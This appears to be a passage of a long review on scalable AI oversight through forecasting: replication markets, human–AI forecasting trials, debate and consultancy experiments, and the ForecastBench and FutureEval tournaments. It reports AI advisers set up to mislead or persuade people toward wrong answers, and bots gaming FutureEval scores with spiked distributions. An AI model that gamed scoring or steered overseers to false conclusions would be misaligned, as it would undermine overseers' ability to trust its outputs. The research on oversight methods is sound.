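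*π* × (*R*/*π*) = *R*,

the same as if they tested everything. With one claim in twenty tested, each tested claim pays twenty times as much. Skipping a claim costs the forecaster the same on average whichever claim it is. As long as the draw is random, honest forecasts also remain the best-paid ones.

The same method could let limited expert time cover more work in AI oversight. An overseer might judge a thousand pieces of a model's work, knowing that specialists will later spend a week on each of ten chosen at random.

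In practice, it is hard to keep the selection of claims for replication random. SCORE started with a random sample, but a replication could go ahead only if a willing team had the money and equipment. Psychology made up 24% of the original sample but 35% of the completed tests. A forecaster could have guessed that a cheap psychology experiment was more likely to be tested than a costly field study, and put more effort into forecasting it. The accuracy measured on tested claims may also not hold for the rest.

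An equal incentive can still be small. Replication Markets advertised a little over $100,000 in payouts for 3,000 claims, or about $33 per claim, shared among all forecasters. Alvaro de Menard, one of its most successful traders, came first in six of the ten market rounds. He skimmed 2,578 papers at about two and a half minutes each, according to Statistical Modeling (2021). The design spread his effort evenly, with very little for each paper. It also made people wait years for most of their money, although Replication Markets paid for its surveys sooner by scoring people's answers against each other's, which required no replications.

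Some projects use forecasts to choose which studies to replicate. In a "decision market" on online experiments, 162 social scientists traded, and the organisers then replicated the 12 studies with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest and two chosen at random. Center for Open Science's *Decision markets predict replicability of online experiments* reports that 83% of the top group replicated and 33% of the bottom group. This large gap comes from the studies the traders were surest about. A test of oversight that resolved only such cases would overstate how well overseers do on the doubtful ones, where help matters most.

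### Predicting Elizabeth Van Nostrand

The random draw can also extend one person's judgment to claims they don't check themselves. *Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* (2019), a two-part post, describes a trial with Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for checking the factual claims in books. The organisers borrowed the idea from iterated amplification, a proposal for training AI in which a model learns to predict what a person would conclude with far more time and help.

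Van Nostrand picked ten claims from a history of the Industrial Revolution, for instance that Britain's legal climate favoured industry more than the Continent's did. She spent three minutes on each and made a first estimate of how likely it was to be true. Forecasters then predicted what her estimate would be after about 45 minutes of research, without knowing which claims she would research. She then researched eight of the ten, chosen at random, for six hours in total. Everyone gave a spread of possible values instead of a single number.

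The organisers recruited 19 forecasters through a mailing list and events connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Some had forecasting records as good as those of superforecasters, the most accurate people in forecasting tournaments. The average of their forecasts scored −0.5 on a logarithmic scale where 0 is perfect, which is roughly the score for giving a 70% chance to something that then happens. A second group, made up of paid online workers, scored about −4, roughly the score for giving such an event a 5% chance. Van Nostrand's own three-minute estimates did about as badly.

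The first group predicted a careful verdict far better than the judge's first impression did. But a group forecast cost about 20% more than having Van Nostrand research the question, and the organisers estimate that money spent on the forecasters bought a little under three-quarters as much information as the same amount spent on her. Most of the gain came from the first two forecasts on each question, so a smaller group might have been nearly as good for much less money.

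The organisers call the trial an exploration, and the groups are only loosely comparable. The organisers added the online workers after the first run had finished. Those workers put in less effort, and nobody told them that Van Nostrand was the judge. Two smaller, earlier trials had predicted her verdicts poorly, according to a footnote in the first part of the post.

The more serious objection is that the forecasters may have learned to predict the judge rather than the truth, because their pay depended on what Van Nostrand would say. Suppose a forecaster thinks a claim has a 30% chance of being true but expects her to settle on 80%. The forecaster earns the most by answering 80%, and the 30% estimate is never recorded. One reader commented that under this scheme, an employee who thinks the boss is systematically biased earns nothing by saying so.

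Another reader suggested that the forecasters and the judge might share a bias, such as a taste for rejecting conventional wisdom, but thought this explained only a small part of the result. With a shared bias, the forecasters would score well even if each was trying to find the truth. One of the organisers replied that they had never claimed to be close to the truth, only to be helping people deliberate, and that mistakes common to a whole society are very hard to escape.

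The trial can't show how large the problem is, because nobody established which of the claims were true. Van Nostrand's verdicts held steady when she spent three more hours on each of two claims and reread her notes on the others a week later, but they could still have been wrong. Before deciding, she had also read the forecasters' evidence with their opinions removed, and it may have swayed her towards the verdicts they predicted.

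The organisers proposed asking forecasters for two numbers, one predicting the judge's answer and one giving their own belief. A forecaster who predicts the judge well but still disagrees may know something the judge doesn't, though a commenter objected that they may have other motives for disagreeing. The organisers also wanted to repeat the trial on questions with a clear factual answer, to measure directly how often a good prediction of the judge is also a good prediction of the truth.

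Training a model on human ratings carries the same risk. SCORE's three machine systems showed a mild version of this problem, because they had some success in matching human judgments but none in identifying which findings would replicate. Rewarding predictions based on real outcomes removes the judge's opinion from the score, which is the main reason to accept the delay.

### What a failed replication establishes

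A replication market pays out on whether a study replicates, which is only evidence about whether the original claim is true. When Andrew Gelman advertised Replication Markets on his blog, he worried about this problem, noting that a claim may be true even if the study gives no good evidence for it.

Tyner and colleagues list several reasons a true claim may fail to replicate. The new sample may be unlucky, the team may make a mistake, or the repeat may differ from the original in an important way that nobody noticed. Their example is a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama as its subject. A team repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president or, in another country, that country's leader. The right choice depends on what the original claim was about.

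Replications of real effects can often fail through bad luck alone. Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if it exists. The replications in the 2015 psychology round and the 2016 economics round had about 90% power to detect an effect as large as the original one. But published effects tend to be exaggerated, and the effects found in replications have averaged about half the original size. A study with 90% power to detect the original effect has only about 37% power to detect one half that size.

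Suppose half of all published findings are real. If the real effects are as large as reported, a finding that fails to replicate still has about a 9% chance of being real. If they are half as large as reported, the chance is about 39%. An overseer who correctly judged such a finding to be real could lose points, as with the mismeasured protein in CASP.

The other two rounds used larger samples, partly to deal with this. Markets were right on 80% of the findings in those two rounds and on 67% in the earlier two. We would expect this gap if some of the markets' apparent errors were really errors in the replications. But the rounds also differed in their fields and traders, and with about 50 findings in each pair of rounds, the gap could be due to chance.

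The definition of success matters even more than the sample size. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 published definitions to their results, and the share of successful replications ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. Some definitions count a replication as a failure if the effect is much smaller than in the original study, even if it is clearly there. Others combine the new data with the old, which makes success more likely. None is simply correct, so designers have to fix one in advance, as they do the scoring rule. They would also do well to check afterwards whether a different definition changes their ranking of overseers.

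A successful replication can also mislead. If the original study used a faulty measure or mistook one cause for another, a faithful repeat will have the same flaw and will probably get the same result. Traders who spot the flaw should still bet on success, because the contract pays on the result, not the explanation. Traders who correctly expect a mistaken claim to replicate would then score best, and a reader who took the high price as a sign that the claim was true would be wrong.

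## People forecasting with help from an AI model

In a November 2023 experiment, participants had to forecast figures that nobody could know yet, and they could follow, question or ignore a language model's advice. This was closer to oversight than a replication market, where traders judge other people's findings without an AI adviser.

### Good advice and bad advice

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, recruited 1,152 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and kept the 991 who were attentive and used their assistant. Participants forecast six quantities for the end of December, more than five weeks away: an index of American transport shares, the number of migrants reaching Europe across the Mediterranean, the computing power of the Bitcoin network, the number of commercial flights, the number of AI papers posted that month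 on the preprint site arXiv, and the price of a dollar in roubles.

Two groups chatted with GPT-4 Turbo, which was then one of the strongest models available and had no internet access. The researchers told one group's model to reason like a superforecaster, starting from how often similar things had happened before, and told the other group's model to neglect these base rates and be overconfident. The control group got an older, weaker model with instructions not to give forecasts.

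The score was the absolute difference between the forecast and the true value, divided by the control group's spread. This score gives forecasters no reason to exaggerate when they forecast quantities, as it would with probabilities, because they do best by naming the value they think the truth is equally likely to fall above or below. Lower is better in every column below.

| Assistant | Average error | Without the Bitcoin question | Group median | Group median without Bitcoin |
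|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Well prompted | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Overconfident | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.28 |

The well-prompted assistant cut people's average error by 24% and the overconfident one by 28%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But when the researchers asked both assistants for forecasts directly, the overconfident one was much less accurate. It was further from the truth on all six questions, and it overestimated Mediterranean arrivals by 471%, compared with 20% for the well-prompted assistant.

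The question about the Bitcoin network's computing power did more than any other to narrow the gap between the two groups. The median forecast among users of the overconfident assistant was five orders of magnitude higher than among users of the well-prompted one, and much closer to the truth. Many users of the well-prompted assistant may have confused the network's computing power with the price of a bitcoin. That assistant's own answer, when asked directly, was only 49% too low, so many of its users evidently did not submit its figure. Without this question, the accuracy gains were 41% with the well-prompted assistant and 29% with the overconfident one. Schoenegger and colleagues find this result more plausible, but they decided to drop the question only after seeing the data.

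Either way, bad advice helped, probably because the control group was easy to beat. Few people know even roughly how many commercial flights there are. The overconfident assistant gave a figure that was 46% too high, which is far better than a guess that is wrong by a factor of a hundred, and its users had the smallest average error on that question. The authors suggest that talking through numbers with a capable model may itself improve people's thinking. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because no group saw a figure without a conversation and no group worked without an assistant.

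This result matters for oversight because people became more accurate with an adviser that the researchers had set up to mislead them. Their improvement is therefore not evidence that they could tell good advice from bad.

Without the Bitcoin question, the overconfident assistant improved the average individual's forecasts but made its users' median forecasts worse than the control group's. Taking a median tends to cancel out mistakes that people make independently, but not mistakes they copy from the same adviser. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) cites an earlier study by Fügener and colleagues in which AI advice similarly helped individuals and harmed the crowd. With all six questions included, however, the overconfident assistant's group had the best medians, so this trial is inconclusive about whether such advice harms group forecasts.

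### When the model is the better forecaster

Schoenegger and colleagues thought the benefit of combining people and models might not last. They compared forecasting with chess, where they said a human partner made a difference to a computer's play only from about 1994 to 2004.

A later trial used live questions and some stronger models. In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) recruited 78 people in Berkeley, California, to forecast events trading on Polymarket, a real-money prediction market. The 30 questions resolved between November 2025 and January 2026. People worked in teams of three but gave individual probabilities. Twelve teams had no AI, and each of the other fourteen had one of four models, ranging from two small open ones to Gemini 3 Pro.

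People working without AI had an average Brier score of 0.147. The four models working alone averaged 0.055, which is much better. People with access to a model averaged roughly 0.135, so they gained very little of the model's advantage.

The scores behind that average varied widely. Ming sorted the AI users afterwards by how they had worked. The 24 who mostly adopted the model's answer scored 0.104, worse than the weakest of the four models alone (0.071). Nine people who used the model to check a guess they had already made scored 0.317, worse than if they had answered 50% every time. Another nine, who argued back and forth with the model, scored 0.038. The market scored slightly better than this last group, at 0.035, although Ming writes that the group matched or beat it.

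These are small groups in a pilot study, and users were not randomly assigned to them. The nine successful users also scored higher on curiosity, intellectual humility and the ability to take another person's perspective, so their way of working may not have caused their accuracy. The nine unsuccessful users are still relevant to the design of oversight tests, because they did roughly what the usual before-and-after test requires, which is to commit to a guess and then consult the model. Their results suggest that guessing first may hurt accuracy, while the earlier work that Bowman and colleagues cite suggests it may help. A careful study would therefore have some overseers skip the first guess to see whether it affects their accuracy.

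Ming also gave 30 people a model that asked questions but withheld answers. Those who would probably have copied its answers scored 0.149, no better than people alone. This suggests the largest group's gain came mostly from copying.

Merging the two forecasts afterwards doesn't reliably help either. In a contest to predict how business ventures would fare, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found that combining the best human expert's judgments with those of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did not improve on the model alone. The same was true of every other human-model pairing the researchers tried. An earlier generation of models benefited more from human forecasts. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, describes research by Schoenegger, Philip Tetlock and others in which models' forecasts improved by 17% to 28% after the models were given human forecasts. Averaging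 the human and machine forecasts improved accuracy even more.

When the AI adviser is clearly the better forecaster, a test that scores only accuracy favours people who believe whatever it says, like the credulous overseer that Sudhir and colleagues describe. Testing whether people can also resist bad advice requires an adviser that sometimes argues for the wrong answer, as happens in debate.

### Models advising each other

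Letting models read and criticise each other's forecasts is one way to get a second opinion without a human. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, tested this on 202 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament. The questions had already resolved, so this was a backtest, though the authors say the models' training data ended before the questions appeared.

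Three models forecast each question separately. Each then read all three forecasts with their reasoning and gave a new probability, and the median of the new probabilities became the group's forecast. Some groups consisted of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others of three copies of one model. The researchers had an AI model condense Metaculus comments into three pieces of background for each question. In some groups every model received all three pieces, and in others each received a different one. The scores below are logarithmic. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time would score 0.693.

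| Group | Before | After | Change | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models, shared information | 0.501 | 0.481 | −0.020 | 0.017 |
| Different models, divided information | 0.475 | 0.453 | −0.022 | 0.18 |
| Same model, shared information | 0.525 | 0.545 | +0.020 | 0.14 |
| Same model, divided information | 0.517 | 0.525 | +0.008 | 0.72 |

The one statistically significant gain, of about 4%, is small, equivalent to raising the typical probability given to what actually happened from about 61% to 62%. The authors did not adjust for having run four tests. The p-value of 0.017 would narrowly miss significance under the simplest adjustment, which divides the 5% threshold by four to give 0.0125. But the two groups with different models improved by similar amounts, which makes a real effect more believable.

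Schneider and Schramm expected models to gain most from discussion when each had information the others lacked. That did not happen, probably because the background information was of little use. Models that received all of it forecast no better, within the margin of error, than models that received none. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether models can pool information through discussion.

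The benefit of variety also appears in research on settled facts. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI judges discuss which of two statements was true. Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in panels of varied models, while accuracy in panels of identical models fell from 51% to 48%, a drop that could be due to chance. When identical judges disagreed, those in the minority tended to adopt the majority's answer, and did so more often when they had been right than when they had been wrong. The researchers also gave the judges in the varied panels different personas, so the mix of models may not fully explain the results.

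The participants in both studies were about equally capable, so neither study shows whether a weaker overseer could follow such a discussion and know whom to believe.

### Debates about settled facts

Most experiments with a weaker overseer use debate, and nearly all use questions whose answers someone already knows. The usual comparison is with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for either the right or a wrong answer, depending on a coin toss.

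*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) compared debate with a single AI adviser, using factual claims about Covid-19 that specialists had checked against journal articles. Of the 68 human judges, half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptics. The advisers were copies of GPT-4o with access to relevant sources. Over 448 sessions of each kind, debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with a single adviser changed little, from 61.4% to 60.0%.

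The single adviser did most of its damage by talking judges out of correct answers. Judges who started with the right answer kept it only 49% of the time when the adviser argued against it. When the adviser correctly challenged a wrong answer, 75% of judges changed their minds, so people were somewhat more open to true arguments than to false ones. Judges' stated confidence was also less accurate with one adviser. Their final judgments had a Brier score of 0.335, which is worse than answering 50% every time, compared with 0.231 after debates.

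*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises three earlier experiments, from 2023 and 2024, that had similar results. Judges were less accurate with a single adviser than with a debate. In the one experiment with human advisers, many of the judges' errors occurred because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

Some of debate's advantage in several experiments came from letting the debaters read a story that the judge could not see, so that they could win by quoting the decisive passage. Forecasting questions have no such hidden text. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the advantage shrinks when the judge can see the text too. The paper's own experiments used programming problems and visual puzzles. The judge, a weaker model, saw both the task and the proposed answer, and a critic then agreed or disagreed with the answer. Adding the critic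 helped in three of five model pairings. In those three, the critic was clearly better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the judge tended to treat the critic's disagreement as evidence in itself. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

A judge may also pick the right answer after a debate because they already knew it. To account for this, Carro and colleagues asked for judgments before and after the debate, and balanced their groups so that about half the judges began with a false belief about the technology in general. For instance, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will be more inclined to believe that American policy in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research on them.

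AI judges given no instructions about what to believe started out far more accurate than the people did.

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 (a small open model) | 72.3% | 47.5% |

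Only the changes for humans, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. The larger models' training data probably included the facts, so there was little for debate to correct. To get around this, the researchers instructed models to hold a false belief. Claude Sonnet 4 was then right 13% of the time before debates and 8% after them, while Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 4% to 20%. These figures are hard to interpret because the instructions also told the models to change their minds if the arguments were good enough. A model that kept its false belief may have failed to respond to good arguments, or it may just have been following its instructions.

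### What changes when the question is open

Using unresolved questions would avoid the problem that the model may already know the answer. GPT-5.2 can't start at 85% on next month's interest rates by remembering them, so researchers wouldn't need to plant a false belief in it. The answers would also come from an outside source, whereas Carro and colleagues wrote their own true and false statements and acknowledge that no specialists verified them.

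Researchers would still need each judge's probability from before the debate to show where the judge started, but they would not have to wonder whether the judge already knew the outcome.

Another drawback of debates about forecasts, besides the wait and the role of chance, is that neither debater is on the true side when the debate takes place. The case for debate as an oversight method depends largely on the idea that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie. On an open question, the debater arguing for the less likely outcome doesn't need to lie, because it can cite real evidence and leave out the rest. A debate about a forecast therefore tests how well people weigh incomplete arguments much more than whether they can catch a falsehood. To test the latter, researchers could let one debater invent evidence in some sessions, provided that the judge has a way to check it.

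Judges should also be asked for a probability rather than a winner. If the best estimate is 30%, a judge who has understood the debate should say 30%, even though one side had the better case. Debate also gives both sides equal room even when one outcome is much more likely, which can pull the judge towards 50%. Suppose an event has a 10% chance and a judge starts at 10%. If an eloquent case for "yes" moves the judge to 30%, the expected Brier score worsens from 0.09 to 0.13. On a toss-up question, the same pull would help anyone who began too confident. A study that used only toss-ups could therefore make debate look helpful merely because debate makes people less certain.

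### The experiment that seems to be missing

No published study seems to have given human judges two opposing AI advisers on questions that were still open. Some researchers have had one model argue both sides of a forecast. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) includes an instruction to simulate a three-turn debate, and *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) includes one to argue first for a high probability and then for a low one. Both methods prompt a single forecaster and involve no overseer for it to persuade.

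The closest experiment used one adviser at a time. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes a February 2025 experiment in which 888 people took a quiz of ten questions with two possible answers each. 180 people worked alone, and the rest chatted with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who could earn a bonus for persuading them. About a third of the questions were forecasts that resolved two weeks later, such as whether Tesla's share price would be higher by then. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Nobody yet knew the right answers to the forecasts, so the researchers told persuaders how the figure had moved over the past two weeks and, when measuring persuasion, counted a continuation of that trend as right. The trend did continue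 for 14 of the 18 forecasting questions.

Over the whole quiz, people working alone got 70% right. People working with Claude got 82% right when it argued for the right answer and 55% when it argued for the wrong one. Human persuaders had smaller effects in both directions. A rough estimate for forecasts alone can be made from the published rates with and without the forecasting questions. On forecasts, people seem to have backed the trend about 78% of the time when Claude argued for it and 43% when Claude argued against it. That difference of about 35 points, on questions where Claude could not know the answer, is almost the same as the difference on questions with settled answers, which Claude did know.

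The design had no opposing adviser and did not collect a judgment before the conversation. One practical problem it revealed was that Claude's influence fell by about a percentage point with each further question, mostly because people became harder to mislead. Anyone who judges many debates in a row will similarly learn that one side always argues for the less likely answer, and may start to discount everything they read.

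A two-sided version could work as follows. The researchers collect yes-or-no questions that resolve within weeks, on subjects most people know little about, and include lopsided ones as well as close calls. The strong model records its own probability, which the judges do not see. One copy of it then argues for "yes" and another for "no". They write at the same time, so that neither gets the last word, and give sources that the judge has time to open. Each judge takes only one or two questions and states a probability before and after, and the system locks both. Other judges answer the same questions under different conditions:

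- A second estimate after the same length of time, with no help.
- The model's probability on its own, without arguments. This would show whether a bare number can do all the work, which the 2023 trial could not rule out.
- One adviser whose side is decided by a coin toss.
- One adviser who may argue for whatever it believes. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* uses this version because forcing an adviser to defend an answer it rejects can make the single-adviser condition artificially weak.

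The researchers could measure the same day whether the debate brought judges closer to the model's private probability, and chance in the outcomes would not affect that comparison. Treating this movement as an improvement assumes that the model's probability is better than the judges' own. The outcomes would later test this assumption, given enough questions.

Judges who see the model's number would probably be the most accurate, since Ming's models forecast so much better than the people using them. Debate doesn't have to beat copying the number when the model is honest and well informed. To find out what debate adds when the model is neither, the researchers could repeat every condition with a model instructed to neglect base rates and be overconfident, like the one Schoenegger and colleagues used. The most useful comparison would then be how much accuracy people lose in each condition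 when the bad model replaces the good one. People who copy the number would make the same errors as the model, and debate would be worth the extra effort if its judges lost much less accuracy.

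## Live tournaments between human and machine forecasters

The two-sided debate experiment needs a model that forecasts better than its judges, and whether one exists depends on who the judges are. Two ongoing tournaments, the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench and Metaculus's FutureEval, compare people and AI systems at forecasting future events. The best human forecasters led both tournaments in 2024 and 2025. By the end of 2026, neither tournament showed a clear difference between them and the best machines.

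### ForecastBench

ForecastBench takes half its questions ("market questions") from four forecasting sites (Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative) and generates the other half from public data series. The data questions follow templates, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a given date. Karger and colleagues set up the benchmark to release new questions every two weeks and give AI teams 24 hours to answer. They put 1,000 questions in the original set so that nobody could realistically fill it in by hand. Entrants forecast each data question at up to eight horizons, from a week to ten years, and give one probability for each market question.

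Many of these questions stay open for a long time. The original design gave each forecast on an unresolved market question a provisional score every night, based on its gap from the site's latest crowd forecast. Crowd forecasts tend to approach the truth as the resolution date gets closer, but until then an entrant does best by predicting the crowd, just as Van Nostrand's forecasters did best by predicting her.

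Because models enter at different times and answer different questions, the benchmark also has to adjust for difficulty. For market questions, it subtracts the Brier score that the market price would have earned on the day forecasts were due. A pseudonymous writer, Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked through the calculation using the benchmark's public code. On the 57 market questions that have resolved from the superforecasters' round, their median forecast scored 0.0830 and the market price 0.1003, so their adjusted score is

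0.0830 − 0.1003 = −0.0173.

The leaderboard then adds the market's average score over all resolved questions, which was 0.0769 in August 2026, and converts the total into an index where higher is better:

(1 − √(0.0769 − 0.0173)) × 100 ≈ 75.6.

That index had been 80.3 in April. The superforecasters had made no new forecasts since then, but the pool of questions had become harder for the market, which lowered everyone's index. Comparisons between dates should therefore use the adjusted score.

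ForecastBench's human forecasts come from a single round in July 2024, when 39 superforecasters answered 200 questions. They beat the best model of the time by a wide and statistically significant margin. The benchmark still uses their median forecast as its human baseline.

### FutureEval

In FutureEval, people and machines forecast the same questions at the same time. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, 173 bots competed between January and April 2026, each a language model with software that searches the news and produces a forecast. Questions included how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March. A new question opened every two hours, day and night, and closed after an hour and a half. Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions and scored the rest once they had resolved, by the end of May.

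Ten professional forecasters, or Pros, answered a random third of the questions. Metaculus picks its Pros for their forecasting records and for explaining their reasoning clearly. The Pros had three days per question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answered in the last 90 minutes of those three days, so they may have had slightly more recent news. Neither side could see the other's forecasts.

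Metaculus then compares two teams. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. The bot team consists of the ten bots that did best on questions the Pros did not answer, so a bot can't get onto the team through luck on the shared questions. For each shared question, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ Pros' probability),

using the probability each team gave to what actually happened. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

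Even with live questions, entrants can gain points without forecasting better. Metaculus found that some bot makers were answering numeric questions with probability distributions that had many narrow spikes at whole numbers. The spikes raised the bots' scores, and people could not easily draw them by hand. Metaculus converted the affected questions to a format that removed the advantage.

### How the gap closed

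The table gives the bot team's score for each season that included a comparison with Pros. The score for the last season comes from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The third column converts each score into the probability the bots typically gave to the actual outcome, as a share of the probability the Pros gave it.

| Season | Bot team's score | Bots' probability relative to Pros' | Statistically significant Pro lead |
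|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 89% | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 91% | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 84% | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | 82% | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 99% | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 99.7% | No |

In the second quarter of 2025, when the Pros gave a 70% probability to something that then happened, the bots typically gave it about 57%. A year later the difference had almost disappeared. The *p*-value for the summer of 2026 is 0.935, which implies a margin of error of about six points either way. Either side could still have a modest lead, but any lead the Pros still have is much smaller than in 2025.

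Metaculus did not compare bots with Pros between mid-2025 and January 2026, so the results don't show when the bots caught up. Better models helped them do so. In a survey after the spring tournament, nine of the ten top-ranked bot makers who replied were using GPT-5.4. The software around the models also improved. For most of the tournament's history, a plain bot that gave a model some news and a short prompt had finished in the top ten, but in spring 2026 the best bot of this kind came 18th.

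Individual Pros still have an edge over individual bots. Pros had nine of the ten best individual scores in spring and six of the ten best in summer, including the top four. Pooling forecasts seems to help bots more than it helps Pros, perhaps because the Pros have already seen one another's forecasts. In Metaculus's spring analysis, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse, and in summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

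ForecastBench produced a similar result with a different method. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the accuracy of several systems was no longer statistically distinguishable from that of superforecasters. The *p*-value for the difference was 0.41 for the leading system, from Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first to rank above superforecasters on market questions. AI systems had already matched superforecasters on data questions in May. The institute considers these results more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

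The Metaculus Cup is a looser contest, with about fifty questions a season and more than a thousand entrants. In spring 2026, people took the top two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten. At that point, Metaculus forecasters gave a bot only a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup. By 20 August, with the contest still running, a bot called laertes was first and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville (2026) reported these standings in *Tetlock Among the Machines* and abandoned a view from a year earlier, that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. De Neufville works with Preseen and so has an interest in the result, but describes the Cup as closer to an exhibition than a strict test.

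Cup rankings favour entrants who answer many questions, so a high rank doesn't necessarily mean more accurate forecasts. One of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd of 1,130 entrants in spring 2026, which put it in the top 3%, but it was also 33rd among the 54 who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions. Luck also affects the rankings, and one of spring's leading bots had fallen to 40th partway through the summer. The autumn Cup doesn't end until 1 January 2027.

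By November, Alexander (2026) stated in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equal or beat top humans on ordinary questions, though not yet on conditional ones ("if X happens, will Y?"). Alexander puts general models such as Claude and ChatGPT about six months behind the specialised systems.

### The dispute over superhuman claims

Metaculus's review *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) describes several announcements of superhuman forecasting that did not hold up, which gives sceptics good reason to be wary. In 2024, Phan and colleagues reported a system with a Brier score of 0.0934 on 177 past questions, slightly better than the human crowd's 0.0952. The lead depended on a statistical correction that they applied only to the system's probabilities. Without it, the system scored 0.0999. Another researcher did not find the same advantage on different questions, and the system's web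 searches may have returned articles written after the forecast date. A later system, AIA Forecaster, scored 0.108 against 0.111 for superforecasters, again on past questions. Its developers said that its live trial of 64 questions was too small to distinguish its accuracy from that of market prices.

Those comparisons with people were backtests. The 2026 results come from live questions, so leakage can't explain them, and the objections to them are different.

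Good Judgment has made the fullest case for live tournaments. It sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a stake in the outcome, but its criticisms of ForecastBench are specific. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that the benchmark compares constantly improving systems with people who made one set of forecasts in 2024. They worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams and revise as news arrives. Hatch, in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, adds that the newer models and the superforecasters answered none of the same questions, which the institute confirmed to Good Judgment. Hatch wants a contest with the same questions, start time, information and scoring rules for both sides, and says that no leading AI company has accepted Good Judgment's invitation to hold one.

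The institute had warned that its comparison relies on an extrapolation that grows less reliable with time. The lack of shared questions may matter less than it appears to. Dominus checked whether the superforecasters' market questions happened to be ones where beating the price is easier or harder, and correcting for this moved their adjusted score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179. But the check covers only one kind of difficulty and can't show how superforecasters would do as a team today. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, and its results don't seem to be out yet.

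The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* compares a single model's forecast with the median forecast of a group of people. As one reader pointed out, this favours the humans, because a group's median is usually more accurate than its typical member.

FutureEval already meets most of Hatch's conditions. Its Pros answer the same current questions as the bots and discuss them with each other. Hatch objects that Pros are not superforecasters, since Good Judgment selects and trains its own people and combines their forecasts in its own way. That is true, but Hatch offers no evidence that superforecasters would beat the Pros on the same questions. In July, *Not So Fast* cited the Pros' large lead over bots to support its case, but most of that lead was gone in the spring and summer results, which Metaculus published later.

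Good Judgment's complaint about the questions is harder to answer. Hatch expects machines to do very well where data are plentiful and conditions stable. The company's clients ask about geopolitics, emerging technology and how institutions will behave, where data are sparse and working out what to ask can be much of the work. ForecastBench presents its market questions as tests of judgment about novel events, but *Not So Fast* notes that the institute's examples included whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Sports databases and temperature records help a great deal in answering those two questions.

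FutureEval's questions are more varied and include geopolitics and law, but 99 shared questions are too few to compare the teams field by field. In spring the bots scored −2.51 on yes-or-no questions and +3.47 on numeric ones, where past data usually help more, which weakly suggests that Good Judgment may be right. De Neufville used to think that hard-to-quantify judgment would protect human forecasters, but now thinks people often use it in place of analysis they don't have time to do. Preseen's system, for example, read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government documents to answer a Cup question. This is a plausible reply about sparse data, but it doesn't address the choice of questions, which no leaderboard measures for people or machines.

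The remaining criticism is that AI systems may be copying market prices. ForecastBench gives entrants a price from ten days before forecasts are due, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus calculated what an entrant would score by submitting that price unchanged. Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 scored significantly worse than this, and none scored significantly better after a correction for multiple tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and each beat the price when tested alone, so copying doesn't fully explain Cassi's score. The superforecasters had also seen the prices, and some mentioned them in their written reasoning.

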